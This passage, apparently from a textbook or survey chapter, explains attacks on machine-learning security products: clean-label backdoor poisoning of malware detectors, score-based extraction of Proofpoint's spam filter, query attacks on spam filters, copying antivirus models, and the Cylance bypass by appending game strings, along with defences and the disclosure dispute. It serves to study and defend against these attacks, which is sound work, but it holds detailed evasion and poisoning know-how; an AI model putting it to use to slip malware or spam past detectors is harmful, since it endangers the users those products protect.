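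The made-up detector from the first section, which computes 3a + 2b − c, illustrates these attributions. Suppose the average file has a = b = 0.5 and c = 2, so the average score is 0.5. A file with a = b = 1 and c = 0 scores 5. If the features vary independently, SHAP attributes 1.5 of the extra 4.5 points to a, 1 to b and 2 to c. Positive attributions push the score towards "malware" and negative ones towards "harmless". The attribution for c is positive because the file has fewer signs of harmlessness than average.

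Adding up the absolute attributions of a feature over all files shows how much the model relies on it. The attacker picks the features with the largest totals and then needs a value for each. One option is to take the rarest value that occurs in the data. Another is to choose the value v that minimises

$$\alpha\,\frac{1}{c_v}+\beta\sum_{x\,:\,x_j=v}|S_j(x)|$$

where c_v is the number of files with value v for feature j, S_j(x) is the feature's attribution in file x, and the weights α and β are both 1 in the experiments. This favours values that are fairly common but tell the model little about whether a file is malicious.

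Rare combinations of feature values make strong triggers because few malicious files in the training set share them. If 50 malicious files have a combination and the attacker adds 6,000 harmless files that also have it, over 99% of the files with that combination are harmless. A model that fits its training data well will probably learn to classify any file with the combination as harmless. But 6,000 files sharing an otherwise rare combination are also easy to spot.

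Severi and colleagues therefore designed a stealthier method, the combined strategy. It picks the feature that points most strongly towards "harmless", chooses a common value of that feature that also points that way, discards all files without that value, and repeats the process on the rest. The final combination therefore occurs in real harmless files, often hundreds or thousands of them. If the attacker instead chooses each value independently, no real file matches the combination once it includes three or four features.

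### Results when the attacker can change any feature

Most of the experiments used EMBER, a public dataset of features from 1.1 million Windows programs. The training set has 600,000 labelled files, half of them malicious, and each file has 2,351 features. The researchers attacked LightGBM, a model that adds up the outputs of 100 decision trees, and a neural network they call EmberNN. They took malware that a clean model had detected, added the trigger to it, and measured how much of it the poisoned model classified as benign.

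With a trigger of eight features and 6,000 poisoned files, or 1% of the training set, LightGBM missed 97% of malware carrying the trigger. With 1,500 poisoned files it missed 69%, and 98% when the trigger was doubled to 16 features. Accuracy on ordinary files stayed at about 98.6%, and the false-positive rate rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. Bursztein recommends testing mail filters by comparing the old and new models on the same traffic. That comparison would therefore reveal little here until malware with the trigger arrived.

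EmberNN was harder to attack and needed larger triggers. With 32 features chosen by the combined strategy and 1% poisoning, it missed 95% of the malware. Adding more poisoned files sometimes weakened the attack. With one 16-feature trigger, the miss rate fell from 79% to 46% when the attacker used 12,000 poisoned files instead of 3,000. When trigger values were chosen independently, a clean EmberNN often classified the poisoned harmless files as malware, which a company might notice if it compared its existing model's verdicts with the new labels.

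### Putting the trigger into real files

The attacker in these experiments could set any feature to any value found in the harmless files, which is impossible with real programs. Most EMBER features are hashed, meaning that a one-way function sorts items such as text strings into a small number of counters, and an attacker can't easily edit a file to produce a chosen count. The other 35 features could be edited directly, but some depended on each other. For example, adding a writable section also raises the total number of sections. After dropping the conflicting features, Severi and colleagues had 17 left, including the file size, the timestamp and the number of web addresses, and they wrote a tool to set them in Windows programs.

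The attack was weaker with 17 features but still worked. By poisoning 1% of the training data, an attacker who could only query LightGBM got 55% of the malware past it.

To check that the altered programs still ran, the researchers took 100 harmless and 100 malicious files and tried to add one trigger designed for LightGBM and another for EmberNN. The tool failed on some files, nearly always because they were already larger than the size the trigger required. Every altered harmless program still looked harmless in a sandbox, an isolated system that runs a file and records what it does. Two commercial antivirus engines also classified these programs the same way as before.

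The malware stopped working more often. Of the 100 malicious files, 93 behaved maliciously before any changes, but 47 did with the LightGBM trigger and 44 with the EmberNN trigger. This matters less to attackers who write their own malware, because they can build it around the trigger from the start.

The combined strategy also worked on other file types. In a set of 10,000 PDF files, poisoning 1.5% of the training data made a random forest (another model built from decision trees) miss 79% of malicious files with the trigger, although results varied widely at lower poisoning rates. On DREBIN, the Android detector that Pierazzi and colleagues evaded, the miss rate was 57% with 2% poisoning. The Android trigger only added entries to the app's manifest, such as permissions, so a defender could probably eliminate much of it by removing unused permissions before training and scanning.

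### Poisoning as a two-level problem

An attacker who poisons training data has to predict what the defender's algorithm will learn from it. This gives an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

$$\max_{P}\;A(\hat\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in D\,\cup\,P}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

Here D is the clean training data, P the poisoned data, and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer on file x with label y. The defender chooses the model parameters θ that minimise the total penalty. The attacker chooses P, within a limit on its size, to maximise A, a measure of the attacker's success with the trained model. For a backdoor, A is the share of malware with the trigger that the model fails to detect, and the attacker also needs accuracy on ordinary files to stay about the same. For an attack that only degrades a filter, A is the error on ordinary items.

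Each change to P changes the trained model, so a simple search would have to retrain it at every step. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov found a shortcut for one kind of model in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). A support vector machine separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible, and only the training points on the margin or on the wrong side of it determine the boundary. If one training point moves slightly and no other point changes its role, the boundary shifts smoothly, and a formula gives the shift without retraining.

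The attack by Biggio and colleagues copies a point from one class and gives it the other class's label. It then moves the point a small step in the direction that most increases the model's penalty on a separate validation set, updates the model, and repeats until the penalty stops rising noticeably. In a test on two artificial clouds of 25 training points each, the point reached a position about as damaging as any nearby. The method also works for curved boundaries. Unlike Severi and colleagues, Biggio and colleagues let the attacker choose the poisoned point's label and aimed to increase errors in general.

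Severi and colleagues avoid solving the two-level problem by calculating SHAP attributions once, on a clean model, and using them to guess which trigger the retrained model will learn. This works for any model that SHAP can explain, but it doesn't guarantee the best trigger. The 2012 method would be hard to apply to LightGBM because decision trees change in jumps when the training data changes.

### Finding the poisoned files

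Severi and colleagues tested three ways of cleaning the training data, each applied to the 32 most important features. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags files that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. The spectral-signature method finds the main direction in which harmless files vary and removes the 15% that stand out most along it. HDBSCAN groups similar files into clusters and removes files from suspiciously tight ones.

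Isolation Forest did best when the trigger values were unusual. The results below are for LightGBM with 6,000 poisoned files and the 17 editable features.

| How the attacker chose the values | Malware missed before clean-up | Poisoned files removed | Harmless files removed | Malware missed after clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | 41% | 6,000 | 11,184 | 1% |
| Fairly common, uninformative values | 44% | 6,000 | 11,480 | 1% |
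| Combined strategy | 17% | 204 | 8,927 | 16% |

The other two methods were much less precise. In the tests on LightGBM, the spectral-signature method removed about 45,000 harmless files and never more than 962 poisoned ones, while HDBSCAN removed at least 93,000 harmless files and missed more than 2,000 poisoned ones. Isolation Forest depended on the choice of features. When the researchers ran it on the full feature list, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files.

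The trigger that was hardest to find was also the least effective, letting through only 17% of the malware. More recent work by Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, suggests that defenders can't rely on this trade-off. They repeated the attack on the 2018 and 2024 versions of EMBER, again poisoning 1% of the training data, and compared triggers placed in random harmless files with those placed in harmless files that resemble malware.

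On the 2018 data, the combined strategy let 47% of the malware through when the attacker poisoned random files and 87% when the poisoned files resembled malware. Isolation Forest caught almost none of the poisoned files in either case. With random files, the attacks were much weaker on the 2024 data. The rare-value strategy let 16% of the malware through, compared with 78% on the 2018 data, and the combined strategy let 7% through. Poisoning files that resemble malware raised the rare-value figure to 99%. Utomo and colleagues also tried giving preference to uninformative values that occur together in harmless files, which let 99% of the malware through on the 2024 data. On the 2018 data, Isolation Forest caught about 1% of the files poisoned this way.

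The researchers worked only in feature space and did not alter real programs. They also kept every label fixed, which may make the attack look more effective than it would be in practice. A harmless program that resembles malware is more likely to set off a false alarm in one of the engines that label it, and a company might then leave it out of the training data or train on it as malware.

*RAMP* (2026) cites work by Zhan and colleagues showing that attackers can also make poisoning more effective by choosing files that are hard for a model to learn. *RAMP* itself proposes another way to strengthen clean-label attacks. Utomo and colleagues list newer defences that look for disagreement between several models, train models in nested stages, or compress the features before clustering, but they tested only the three older kinds.

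A similar problem arose earlier in network intrusion detection. Severi and colleagues recount that in 2008, Gabriela Cretu and colleagues trained many small models on different portions of network traffic and had them vote on which data to discard. This should help most when the poisoned traffic falls into a few portions, because the models trained on the others can outvote the affected ones. Poisoned traffic spread evenly across the portions would be harder to catch.

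### When the attacker can't see the training data

One objection is that an attacker rarely knows which files a company trains on. Biggio and colleagues conceded in 2012 that assuming such knowledge was generally unrealistic, but argued that an attacker could collect similar data and use it to design the attack, and that assuming full knowledge shows the worst case.

Severi and colleagues tested this reply. When the attacker designed the trigger using only 20% of the training data, the poisoned model's accuracy on malware with the trigger changed by only about four percentage points. Designing the trigger on EmberNN and using it against LightGBM also worked well when the attacker could edit all features. The attack was much weaker when the attacker was limited to 20% of the data, a different type of model, 17 editable features and the combined strategy all at once. Detection of malware with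 the trigger fell by only about 11% with 1% poisoning, and by about 40% with 4%.

*Checkerboard* (2026) reports a strong clean-label attack on image classifiers. A formula generates the trigger without any training data. The result may not carry over to malware, because an image can hold almost any pattern, while a trigger added to a program must not stop it from running.

The attacker also has to know which features the classifier uses, a limitation that Severi and colleagues acknowledge. Part of a scanner often runs on the customer's computer, where an attacker can study it. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, reports that Kaspersky researchers learned which features one of the company's own cloud-based malware models used. They did so by reverse-engineering the program that extracted those features locally.

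These replies deal with designing a trigger, but the attacker also needs the company to train on enough of the poisoned files. The experiments put every poisoned file into the training set. A real company may remove near-duplicates, train on only a sample of the files, or favour sources it trusts. Poisoning 1% of 100 million training files takes a million programs, and an attacker who submits extra ones to allow for losses is more likely to attract attention. Nobody in these studies measured how many submitted files a company would use.

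### The VirusTotal samples

ATLAS includes one suspected case of poisoning through a shared service, which it dates to 2020. Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had submitted many samples of it to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples had equivalent text strings and the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers concluded that someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to produce variants of a single file. Some of the variants did not run, but several security companies still classified them as the ransomware.

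MITRE also states that these samples poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to recognise the family. That claim appears to be an inference, because the catalogue lists no source for the case, names no affected model and reports no change in what any scanner detected. It lists the attacker as unknown, so the motive is unknown too. The attacker may have wanted to damage the training data, or may only have been testing whether rewritten ransomware could get past the scanners.

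Even if the aim was poisoning, the case differs from the attack of Severi and colleagues. The scanners labelled these files as ransomware, so a model trained on them would learn to block similar files, including broken ones, and would not learn to treat any feature as a sign that a file is safe. The case still shows that a stranger can get many altered files into a shared service and have several companies label them. McAfee noticed the files because they were near-copies of one another, but an attacker planting a backdoor could put the trigger into thousands of unrelated programs. MITRE advises companies to record where each item in their training data came from, which would let them check whether a group of files with an unusual combination of features came from a few accounts.

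## Copying a spam filter from the scores it revealed (Proofpoint, 2019)

An attacker who can't add to a company's training data can still learn a lot from its product's outputs. In 2019, the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers demonstrated this on Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial product that checks a company's incoming mail. The product wrote spam scores into email headers. Pearce and Landers collected scores, trained their own model to reproduce them, and used the copy to learn which words received favourable scores.

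Pearce and Landers presented the work at the DerbyCon security conference and released their code. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), they describe the code as a tool for "stealing scored datasets" and building a copy-cat model from them. In March 2020 MITRE published the finding as CVE-2019-20634, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Most entries concern programming errors, but this one concerns scores that the product was designed to add.

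### How the scores reached outsiders

Proofpoint's customers mainly use the score header to see how the product rated a message once it has reached their other systems. The header normally stays inside the customer's organisation, but Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that bounce messages could carry it to outside senders. If someone writes to an address that doesn't exist, the product scores the email, adds the header and passes the email to the customer's mail server. The server has no such mailbox, so it returns the message with the header still attached. The sender then has a score for a text they chose and can repeat the process with another.

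To extract a model from answers like these, an attacker collects items of the kind the target judges, submits them, and records the results. The attacker then chooses features, often by guesswork, and trains a model with the target's answers as labels. These labels include the target's mistakes, which the attacker wants to reproduce because they may be exploitable. To test the copy, the attacker measures how often it agrees with the target on items not used in training. A good copy can be used in a transfer attack. A later attack on Gmail also began with a substitute model.

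### Four scores are enough for three words

Suppose a filter checks only whether an email contains "winner", "meeting" and "invoice", and adds up a weight for each word present plus a constant:

$$s(x)=b+w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3$$

Each x is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not. The attacker sends four emails.

| Words in the email | Score returned | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 2 | b = 2 |
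| "winner" | 6 | weight of "winner" = 6 − 2 = 4 |
| "meeting" | −1 | weight of "meeting" = −1 − 2 = −3 |
| "invoice" | 3 | weight of "invoice" = 3 − 2 = 1 |

The attacker can now calculate the score of each of the eight possible combinations. If the filter blocks anything that scores 5 or more, it will block an email with "winner" alone, but adding "meeting" brings the score down to 3 and gets it through.

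A linear scorer with d features has d weights and one constant, and each scored email gives one linear equation in these unknowns. The scores of the empty email and the d single-word emails therefore determine the scorer exactly. With fewer than d + 1 scores, many sets of weights would fit.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Florian Tramèr and colleagues described such equation-solving attacks on online services that return a confidence value with each answer. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the number of equations needed for logistic regression, which converts a linear score s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−s). The attacker recovers s by computing ln(p/(1 − p)) and then solves the same d + 1 equations.

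Pearce and Landers didn't know which features Proofpoint computed or whether its score was linear in them, so they had to fit an approximate model to many scored emails.

### When the filter returns only a verdict

Without scores, the attacker learns much less about the three-word filter. Of the eight possible emails, it blocks the two that contain "winner" but not "meeting". Adding or removing "invoice" never changes the outcome, so the attacker couldn't tell that the word has a weight even from the verdicts on all eight emails. But a spammer who only wants to get past the filter doesn't need to know that weight.

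Lowd and Meek built their 2005 analysis on this difference. Their attacker wants a message that gets through with as few changes as possible, and doesn't try to recover the whole filter. Let c(x) be 1 if the filter blocks message x and 0 if it lets x through, and let a(x) be the cost of changing the intended spam into x. The attacker's target is the minimal adversarial cost:

$$\mathrm{MAC}(c,a)=\min_{x\,:\,c(x)=0}a(x)$$

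The attacker starts with one blocked and one accepted message and may submit any others. Lowd and Meek call a type of filter efficiently attackable if the attacker can always reach this minimum, or come within a fixed factor of it, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the filter's description.

For linear filters whose features can take any numerical value, the attacker can get as close to the minimum as they like. They change the blocked message into the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the filter's verdict changes. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. The attacker uses binary search on that feature's value to get very close to the threshold, then measures how far each other feature has to move to cross it. Features with larger weights need smaller moves, so these distances give all the weights up to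 a common scale. Each extra binary digit of precision takes about one more query per feature.

An attacker can't gradually adjust a feature that records only whether a word is present. Lowd and Meek proved that for such yes-or-no features, even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. But they found a way to get a message through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker lists the differences between the intended spam and an accepted message, then undoes each one that isn't needed to pass the filter. The attacker also tries replacing two changes with one, and stops when neither step shortens the list.

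Suppose the spammer wants to get an email containing "winner" and "invoice" past the three-word filter, and knows that an email with only "meeting" gets through. The two emails differ in three words, so the spammer starts from the accepted email and changes one word at a time. The filter still accepts the email after the spammer adds "winner" and then "invoice", but blocks it once "meeting" is removed. After these three queries, the spammer knows that adding "meeting" to the original email is enough to get it through.

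Lowd and Meek tested the method on two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, which fit their weights differently. Both were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. The filters had almost 290,000 features, but the simulated spammer could change only words from a list. Each row below summarises 1,000 runs, leaving out those in which the spammer never found a first word that mattered (16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy).

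| Word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
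| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

No result had a cost more than 1.5 times the minimum. The filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail, far more than most users would accept. A more lenient filter would probably have been easier to get past.

If the same filters had returned their linear scores, 23,001 queries would have given the exact weight of every dictionary word, and the spammer could have reused them for any number of later messages. With only verdicts, the typical run took five to eleven times as many queries to disguise a single email. Lowd and Meek point out that a spammer with some knowledge of the subject could use far fewer queries.

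The spammer also needs to see how the filter classifies messages. Lowd and Meek assumed the spammer had a test account behind the target filter. Spammers have also used tracking pixels, tiny images that load from the sender's server when someone opens the message. According to the technology site 150sec, this feedback cut the number of words a spammer needed from hundreds to fewer than thirty.

### Proofpoint's reply

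Proofpoint confirmed that the issue affected all versions of Email Protection, but argued that it posed little danger. The score the researchers had modelled, "mlxlogscore", was an interim value inside an engine called MLX, and the product did not use it directly to block spam. MLX detected only spam, not viruses or malware. Proofpoint also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy would soon be out of date.

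The vast majority of customers also ran a second, newer engine, the Stateful Composite Scoring Service. It updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, which Proofpoint said made it immune to copying from a batch of collected scores. A separate product, Targeted Attack Protection, was not affected. Proofpoint rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. It recommended that customers set the product to check that a recipient exists before passing a message on, which prevents the bounces, and said they could also stop adding the score header.

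The second engine is the most convincing part of this reply, because a spammer who has copied MLX still doesn't know how an engine that adapts to each recipient will treat the message. However, some customers didn't have that engine, and Proofpoint published no test of how well it stopped emails written using the copy.

The five-minute updates are harder to assess. They make a copy useless only if they change the weights of the words the attacker has found, and Proofpoint gave no figures for that. An attacker who was still receiving bounces could also have collected fresh scores. In 2005, Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of a filter would remain useful if the filter was retrained frequently.

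The score was interim, which makes it a less reliable guide to the final verdict, but it could still help a spammer if later steps depended on it. Proofpoint didn't dispute that outsiders could obtain scores and build a copy. The low rating is consistent with this, because it reflects a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. It therefore counts the leak but not any spam that might get through as a result. In its version of the rating, Proofpoint also acknowledged that working exploit code existed.

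Accounts differ on whether the researchers got past the live product. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, they used what they had learned to get malicious emails past it undetected. MITRE's entry describes only emails that receive preferable scores "with a goal of delivering malicious emails". Neither account gives the number of emails sent or delivered, so although the case is good evidence that the scores leaked, it is weak evidence that spam got through.

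### Copying antivirus products

Antivirus products usually return only a verdict, and they combine learned models with signatures and other checks. In *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, Rigaki and Garcia (2022) tried to copy four leading products that advertised their use of machine learning. They also attacked three published malware classifiers.

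They chose their queries in rounds. They trained a first copy on a few labelled files, had the target label the files the copy was least certain about, and trained again. Those files lie near the copy's boundary between harmful and harmless, and tend to be the most informative. Copies of the published classifiers reached about 98% to 99% agreement with the originals after at most 25,000 queries, although the originals had learned from between 600,000 and many millions of files.

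Rigaki and Garcia allowed 4,000 queries for the antivirus products and set each copy's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate. The best copies, which were also trained on a large public dataset whose labels came from elsewhere, agreed with the products on 97% to 99% of test files. The same kind of neural network never exceeded 83% agreement without that dataset, but reached at least 95% with it even when the queries were chosen at random. The extra data therefore mattered more than choosing the queries cleverly.

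These agreement rates are less impressive next to the products' own accuracy on the same files.

| Product | Product's accuracy | Best copy's agreement with the product |
|---|---|---|
| AV1 | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| AV2 | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| AV3 | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| AV4 | 96.9% | 96.9% |

AV1 classified 98.2% of the files correctly, so a detector that was always right would have agreed with it on 98.2% of them without querying it. High agreement can therefore mean that the copy and the product are both good at recognising malware, rather than that the copy has learned the product's particular mistakes.

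Rigaki and Garcia used their copies of the antivirus products to design malware padded with sections from harmless programs. With the products offline, AV1's detection rate fell from 89% to about 56% and AV3's from 77% to about 48%, but AV2 and AV4 held up much better. Once the products could go online and update, AV3 caught over 82% of the altered files and AV4 almost all of them, while AV1 stayed below 60%. Malware designed using the published classifiers evaded the products about as well as malware designed using the copies. They still expect copies to be more useful over time, since a fixed public model won't keep up with new malware. Designing the malware using the products themselves gave better results, but it was very slow, and most of the products soon detected the altered files when online.

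Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence of copying in *Breaking the Black Box*, which tested 11 antivirus products. Their copies agreed with the products on 97.4% of files on average, while the products were right on only 91.5%. One product, F-Prot, was right on 66% of the files and its copy agreed with it on 98%, so the copy must have learned many of the product's errors. Rigaki and Garcia's methods, retrained on the same files, reached about 94.5% agreement.

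The improvement came from finding the few bytes in each malicious file on which the verdict depended. Yang and colleagues searched for them by masking part of the file and checking whether the product still detected it. Each check roughly halves the region left to search, so finding one position in a one-megabyte file (about 2²⁰ bytes) takes around 20 queries. The average was 19.2 queries per position and 66.5 per malicious file. The copies then learned to predict where these bytes would be in new files.

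Altering the predicted regions got 84% of malware past the products on average. Inserting such regions into harmless programs made nine of the products raise false alarms, so an attacker could also get legitimate software blocked. The tests covered only scans of files at rest, and the researchers note that behavioural or cloud analysis might still catch the malware. The researchers also focused on files whose detection depended on fewer than 20 positions, which may have favoured simple signatures over learned rules.

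The method needs about 6.7 million queries for each product (66.5 for each of the 100,478 malicious training files), compared with the 4,000 that Rigaki and Garcia allowed. Yang and colleagues could make that many because the products ran on their own computers without query limits.

Their results are also relevant to Proofpoint's argument about updates. For seven products that kept receiving updates, average agreement fell only from 97.5% to 95.9% over seven months. The altered malware's success rate fell by 7 percentage points on average, and by 16 against Windows Defender. But the researchers used the same test files throughout, and vendors have little reason to change their verdicts on old malware. Spam rules that change every five minutes may make a copy outdated much faster.

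A copy doesn't have to be the same type of model as the target. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), a small neural network learns from the verdicts of a random forest of 200 decision trees. The forest has no useful gradient, so an attacker can use the network's gradient to prepare a transfer attack.

### The price of revealing less

Hiding scores is the easiest countermeasure. Proofpoint said that removing its header did not affect the product's performance, although administrators would lose a convenient way to see why the filter handled a message as it did. Checking recipients keeps the header available inside the company, but someone has to maintain the list of valid addresses or the product may reject mail for a new employee. Neither step hides the verdict from an attacker who has an account behind the filter. Hiding scores also gives little protection when attackers can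 reverse-engineer the software, as researchers did with Cylance's malware scanner in 2019.

A query limit would have to be low to stop an attack that needs only 4,000 queries. An office with 400 computers that each check ten new files a day makes that many queries daily. An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts or installations. Slowing each answer delays honest users too, and Rigaki and Garcia expect delays would make copies more attractive, since an attacker can test a copy at full speed.

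Yang and colleagues suggest that vendors check for signs of tampering before a scan and give suspected probers random or misleading answers. A vendor could notice the byte-masking attack because it submits many slightly different versions of one file. But developers testing successive builds of a program do something similar, and a misleading answer could block their harmless software or approve an infected file. Yang and colleagues also propose switching randomly between several sets of detection patterns, or updating the patterns more often. They warn that some of these measures may reduce accuracy or slow the product down. Random switching would also make it harder for an administrator to reproduce and report a false alarm.

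Some defences developed for other kinds of model don't suit security products well. Adding noise to confidence values doesn't help when the product returns only a verdict, because the only way to add noise to a verdict is to give a wrong one. Watermarking trains a model to give unusual answers to a few special inputs, so its owner can recognise a stolen copy by querying it. Rigaki and Garcia point out that this works only if the owner can query the copy, and a malware author has no reason to publish one.

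## Harmless text that made malware look safe (Cylance, 2019)

Pearce and Landers had to reconstruct Proofpoint's filter from the scores in bounced emails. Attacking a malware scanner can be easier, because many scanners run their trained model on the customer's computer. One such scanner was CylancePROTECT, sold by Cylance, an antivirus company owned by BlackBerry. In July 2019, two researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber showed that the scanner accepted most of the malware they tried when they added text from a video game to the end of each file.

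Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini chose Cylance because its product was easy to obtain and relied mainly on machine learning. They wanted to know whether such a product could withstand a determined attacker without relying on older methods such as signatures, which match files against known malware. In SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Ashkenazy says that the analysis, the attack and the blog post together took about a week.

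### How the researchers studied the scanner

Skylight Cyber's researchers describe their work in *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019). With detailed logging switched on, the product's log gave each file a score from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most harmless). (In the earlier examples, a higher score meant a more malicious file.) The researchers tested Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords, with one byte changed. It scored −852, so the model still rated it as malicious. They then found that a small program they wrote could call the product's scoring component directly, which let them score as many files as they liked.

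The scanner measured many properties of a file and compared them with stored values. For example, it checked the file's timestamp against 3,523 date ranges. Each match raised or lowered some of the 7,000 feature values. A neural network converted these to 256 numbers, then to another 256, and then to the score.

A second mechanism, which could override the network, stored profiles of a few dozen program families. If a file's features were close enough to a profile, the product treated the file as known to be good or bad. The researchers considered disguising malware as an approved program, but a match depended on thousands of features, some of which were extremely hard to change.

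Strings, the pieces of readable text inside a program, were much easier to change. The scanner looked up each string in a large table, and each match changed some feature values. The table contained only hashes (short codes computed from the strings), so the researchers couldn't read the strings. However, one of the stored profiles had the name of a popular online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had first made an exception for the game and later retrained the model to classify it correctly, which might have left the model biased towards the game's text.

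The researchers bought the game, extracted about 5 MB of strings and appended them to the Mimikatz file. The file's score rose from −852 to +999. They then discarded every string that wasn't in Cylance's table, which left about 60 KB of text, and the attack still worked.

SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution* presents the exception for the game as the cause of the bias, but Skylight offered this only as a guess. In September, Skylight reported that many other games worked just as well. The scanner's main weakness was therefore probably how heavily its score depended on text anyone could copy.

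### Why adding text was enough

Windows doesn't run text appended to the end of a program, so the malware worked as before. The file still contained all the evidence of harm, but the model weighed it against a large amount of new evidence that the file was harmless. An attack that only adds content is called an *additive attack*. The attacks on PDF and Android detectors described in the first section were also additive.

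*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes two ways that adding harmless features can cause a neural network to misclassify malware. The network's first layer computes many intermediate values, each from a weighted sum of the features present. Some of these values indicate malware and others indicate harmless software. In *cancellation*, harmless features with negative weights reduce a sum that indicates malware. In *accumulation*, many weak harmless features together outweigh the evidence of malware. When Herzog and colleagues attacked an Android detector, the share of malware-indicating values that were active fell from 28% to 13%.

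Skylight got better results by appending the same text several times. The effect may have accumulated, since each copy presumably changed the feature values in the same way again.

### What the success rates measured

Skylight tested the attack on ten malware samples from the Center for Internet Security's list of the most common malware in May 2019, and reported that it worked on all of them. Skylight then tried 384 malicious files from online repositories. The scanner still detected some of these after Skylight added the text once, although their scores improved. With several copies of the text, the average score reached 750 and the scanner accepted 88.54% of the files.

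The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), or vulnerability note VU#489481, gives two other success rates. The center, at Carnegie Mellon University, publishes warnings about software flaws.

| Source of the figure | Files tested | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Skylight Cyber | Top ten malware of May 2019 | 100% |
| Skylight Cyber | 384 files from online repositories, with the text added several times | 88.54% |
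| CERT Coordination Center, quoting reports | Malicious files, number not given | About 85% |
| Cylance's internal tests, quoted by the CERT Coordination Center | Not given | 50% |

The 85% may also come from Skylight's work. *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019) attributes a figure of 84% to Skylight's tests. Both figures could describe the attack before Skylight repeated the text, but neither source explains the difference.

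Cylance's 50% figure is hard to compare with the others without knowing which malware the company used or how it altered the files. Even at that rate, an attacker with two suitable pieces of malware could expect one to get through. The attacker could find out which one by testing both on a private copy of the scanner. CERT concluded that the attack would take little effort whichever figure was right, and that unskilled attackers could use it.

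### Cylance's repair

Cylance confirmed the problem on the day Skylight published. Three days later, BlackBerry (2019) disputed the description "universal bypass". It said the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances, and pointed out that the product had other protections, such as controls on memory and scripts. Skylight had run altered malware on virtual machines protected by Cylance without anything blocking it, but did not say which of these protections were switched on.

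BlackBerry announced a repair in three parts:

- The parser, which extracts features from files, now checked for signs that someone had manipulated them.
- The model now detected when certain features had a disproportionate influence.
- The company removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

BlackBerry had already fixed the version that scored files in the cloud, and said that installed copies would get an update within days.

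The second change resembles the cap of three units on c in the toy detector from the first section (3a + 2b − c, blocked at 2 or more). That cap kept the example file blocked, but a malicious file with only a = 1 starts at 3, and three units of c lower its score to 0. A cap therefore protects best against malware that scores high before any harmless features are added.

CERT expected the patch to stop Skylight's particular strings and make similar attacks harder to find. It doubted that the patch would stop the whole class of attack, because the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this doubt on attacks against similar models in facial recognition and self-driving cars, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files made deception harder. Biggio and colleagues had provided some in 2013, when they evaded PDF detectors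 just by adding keywords. Their results support CERT's doubt, although they don't show how well Cylance's patched model would resist attack.

CERT advised customers to keep other layers of protection, such as scanning on mail servers and web proxies. It told developers to keep signatures and hand-written rules alongside machine learning, and to test their models with adversarial toolkits such as CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

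In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported a test by SE Labs, an independent company that BlackBerry had asked to check the repair. SE Labs altered common malware with Skylight's technique and others, and the latest version of CylancePROTECT detected every altered file. BlackBerry did not give the number of files or describe the other techniques. On 7 September, Skylight wrote that the attack still worked on the home edition, Cylance SmartAV, and that it had been unable to check the business edition. Both reports may be right, because they concern different products.

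### The argument over disclosure

Researchers who find a security flaw usually tell the vendor before they publish. Ashkenazy and Zini didn't tell Cylance first because they "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability". In their view, they had tested the idea of relying on AI alone, and Cylance was only an example. Loeb called the way they disclosed their findings "completely irresponsible" and thought Skylight had lost its credibility as a result.

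BlackBerry called the problem a vulnerability and encouraged researchers to contact the company directly. CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, used the same word and referred readers to CERT's note. That note listed no CVE number, although the leak of Proofpoint's scores later received one.

Telling a vendor about a flaw before publishing it gives the company time to fix it. Ashkenazy said that a quick fix, such as a blacklist, would be easy to defeat. To remove the underlying bias, Cylance would have to choose its features differently, rely much less on strings, retrain the model and test it thoroughly. A few weeks' notice might not have been enough for that. But BlackBerry changed its cloud scoring within three days, so even a week's notice would have let it make that change before attackers read about the method.

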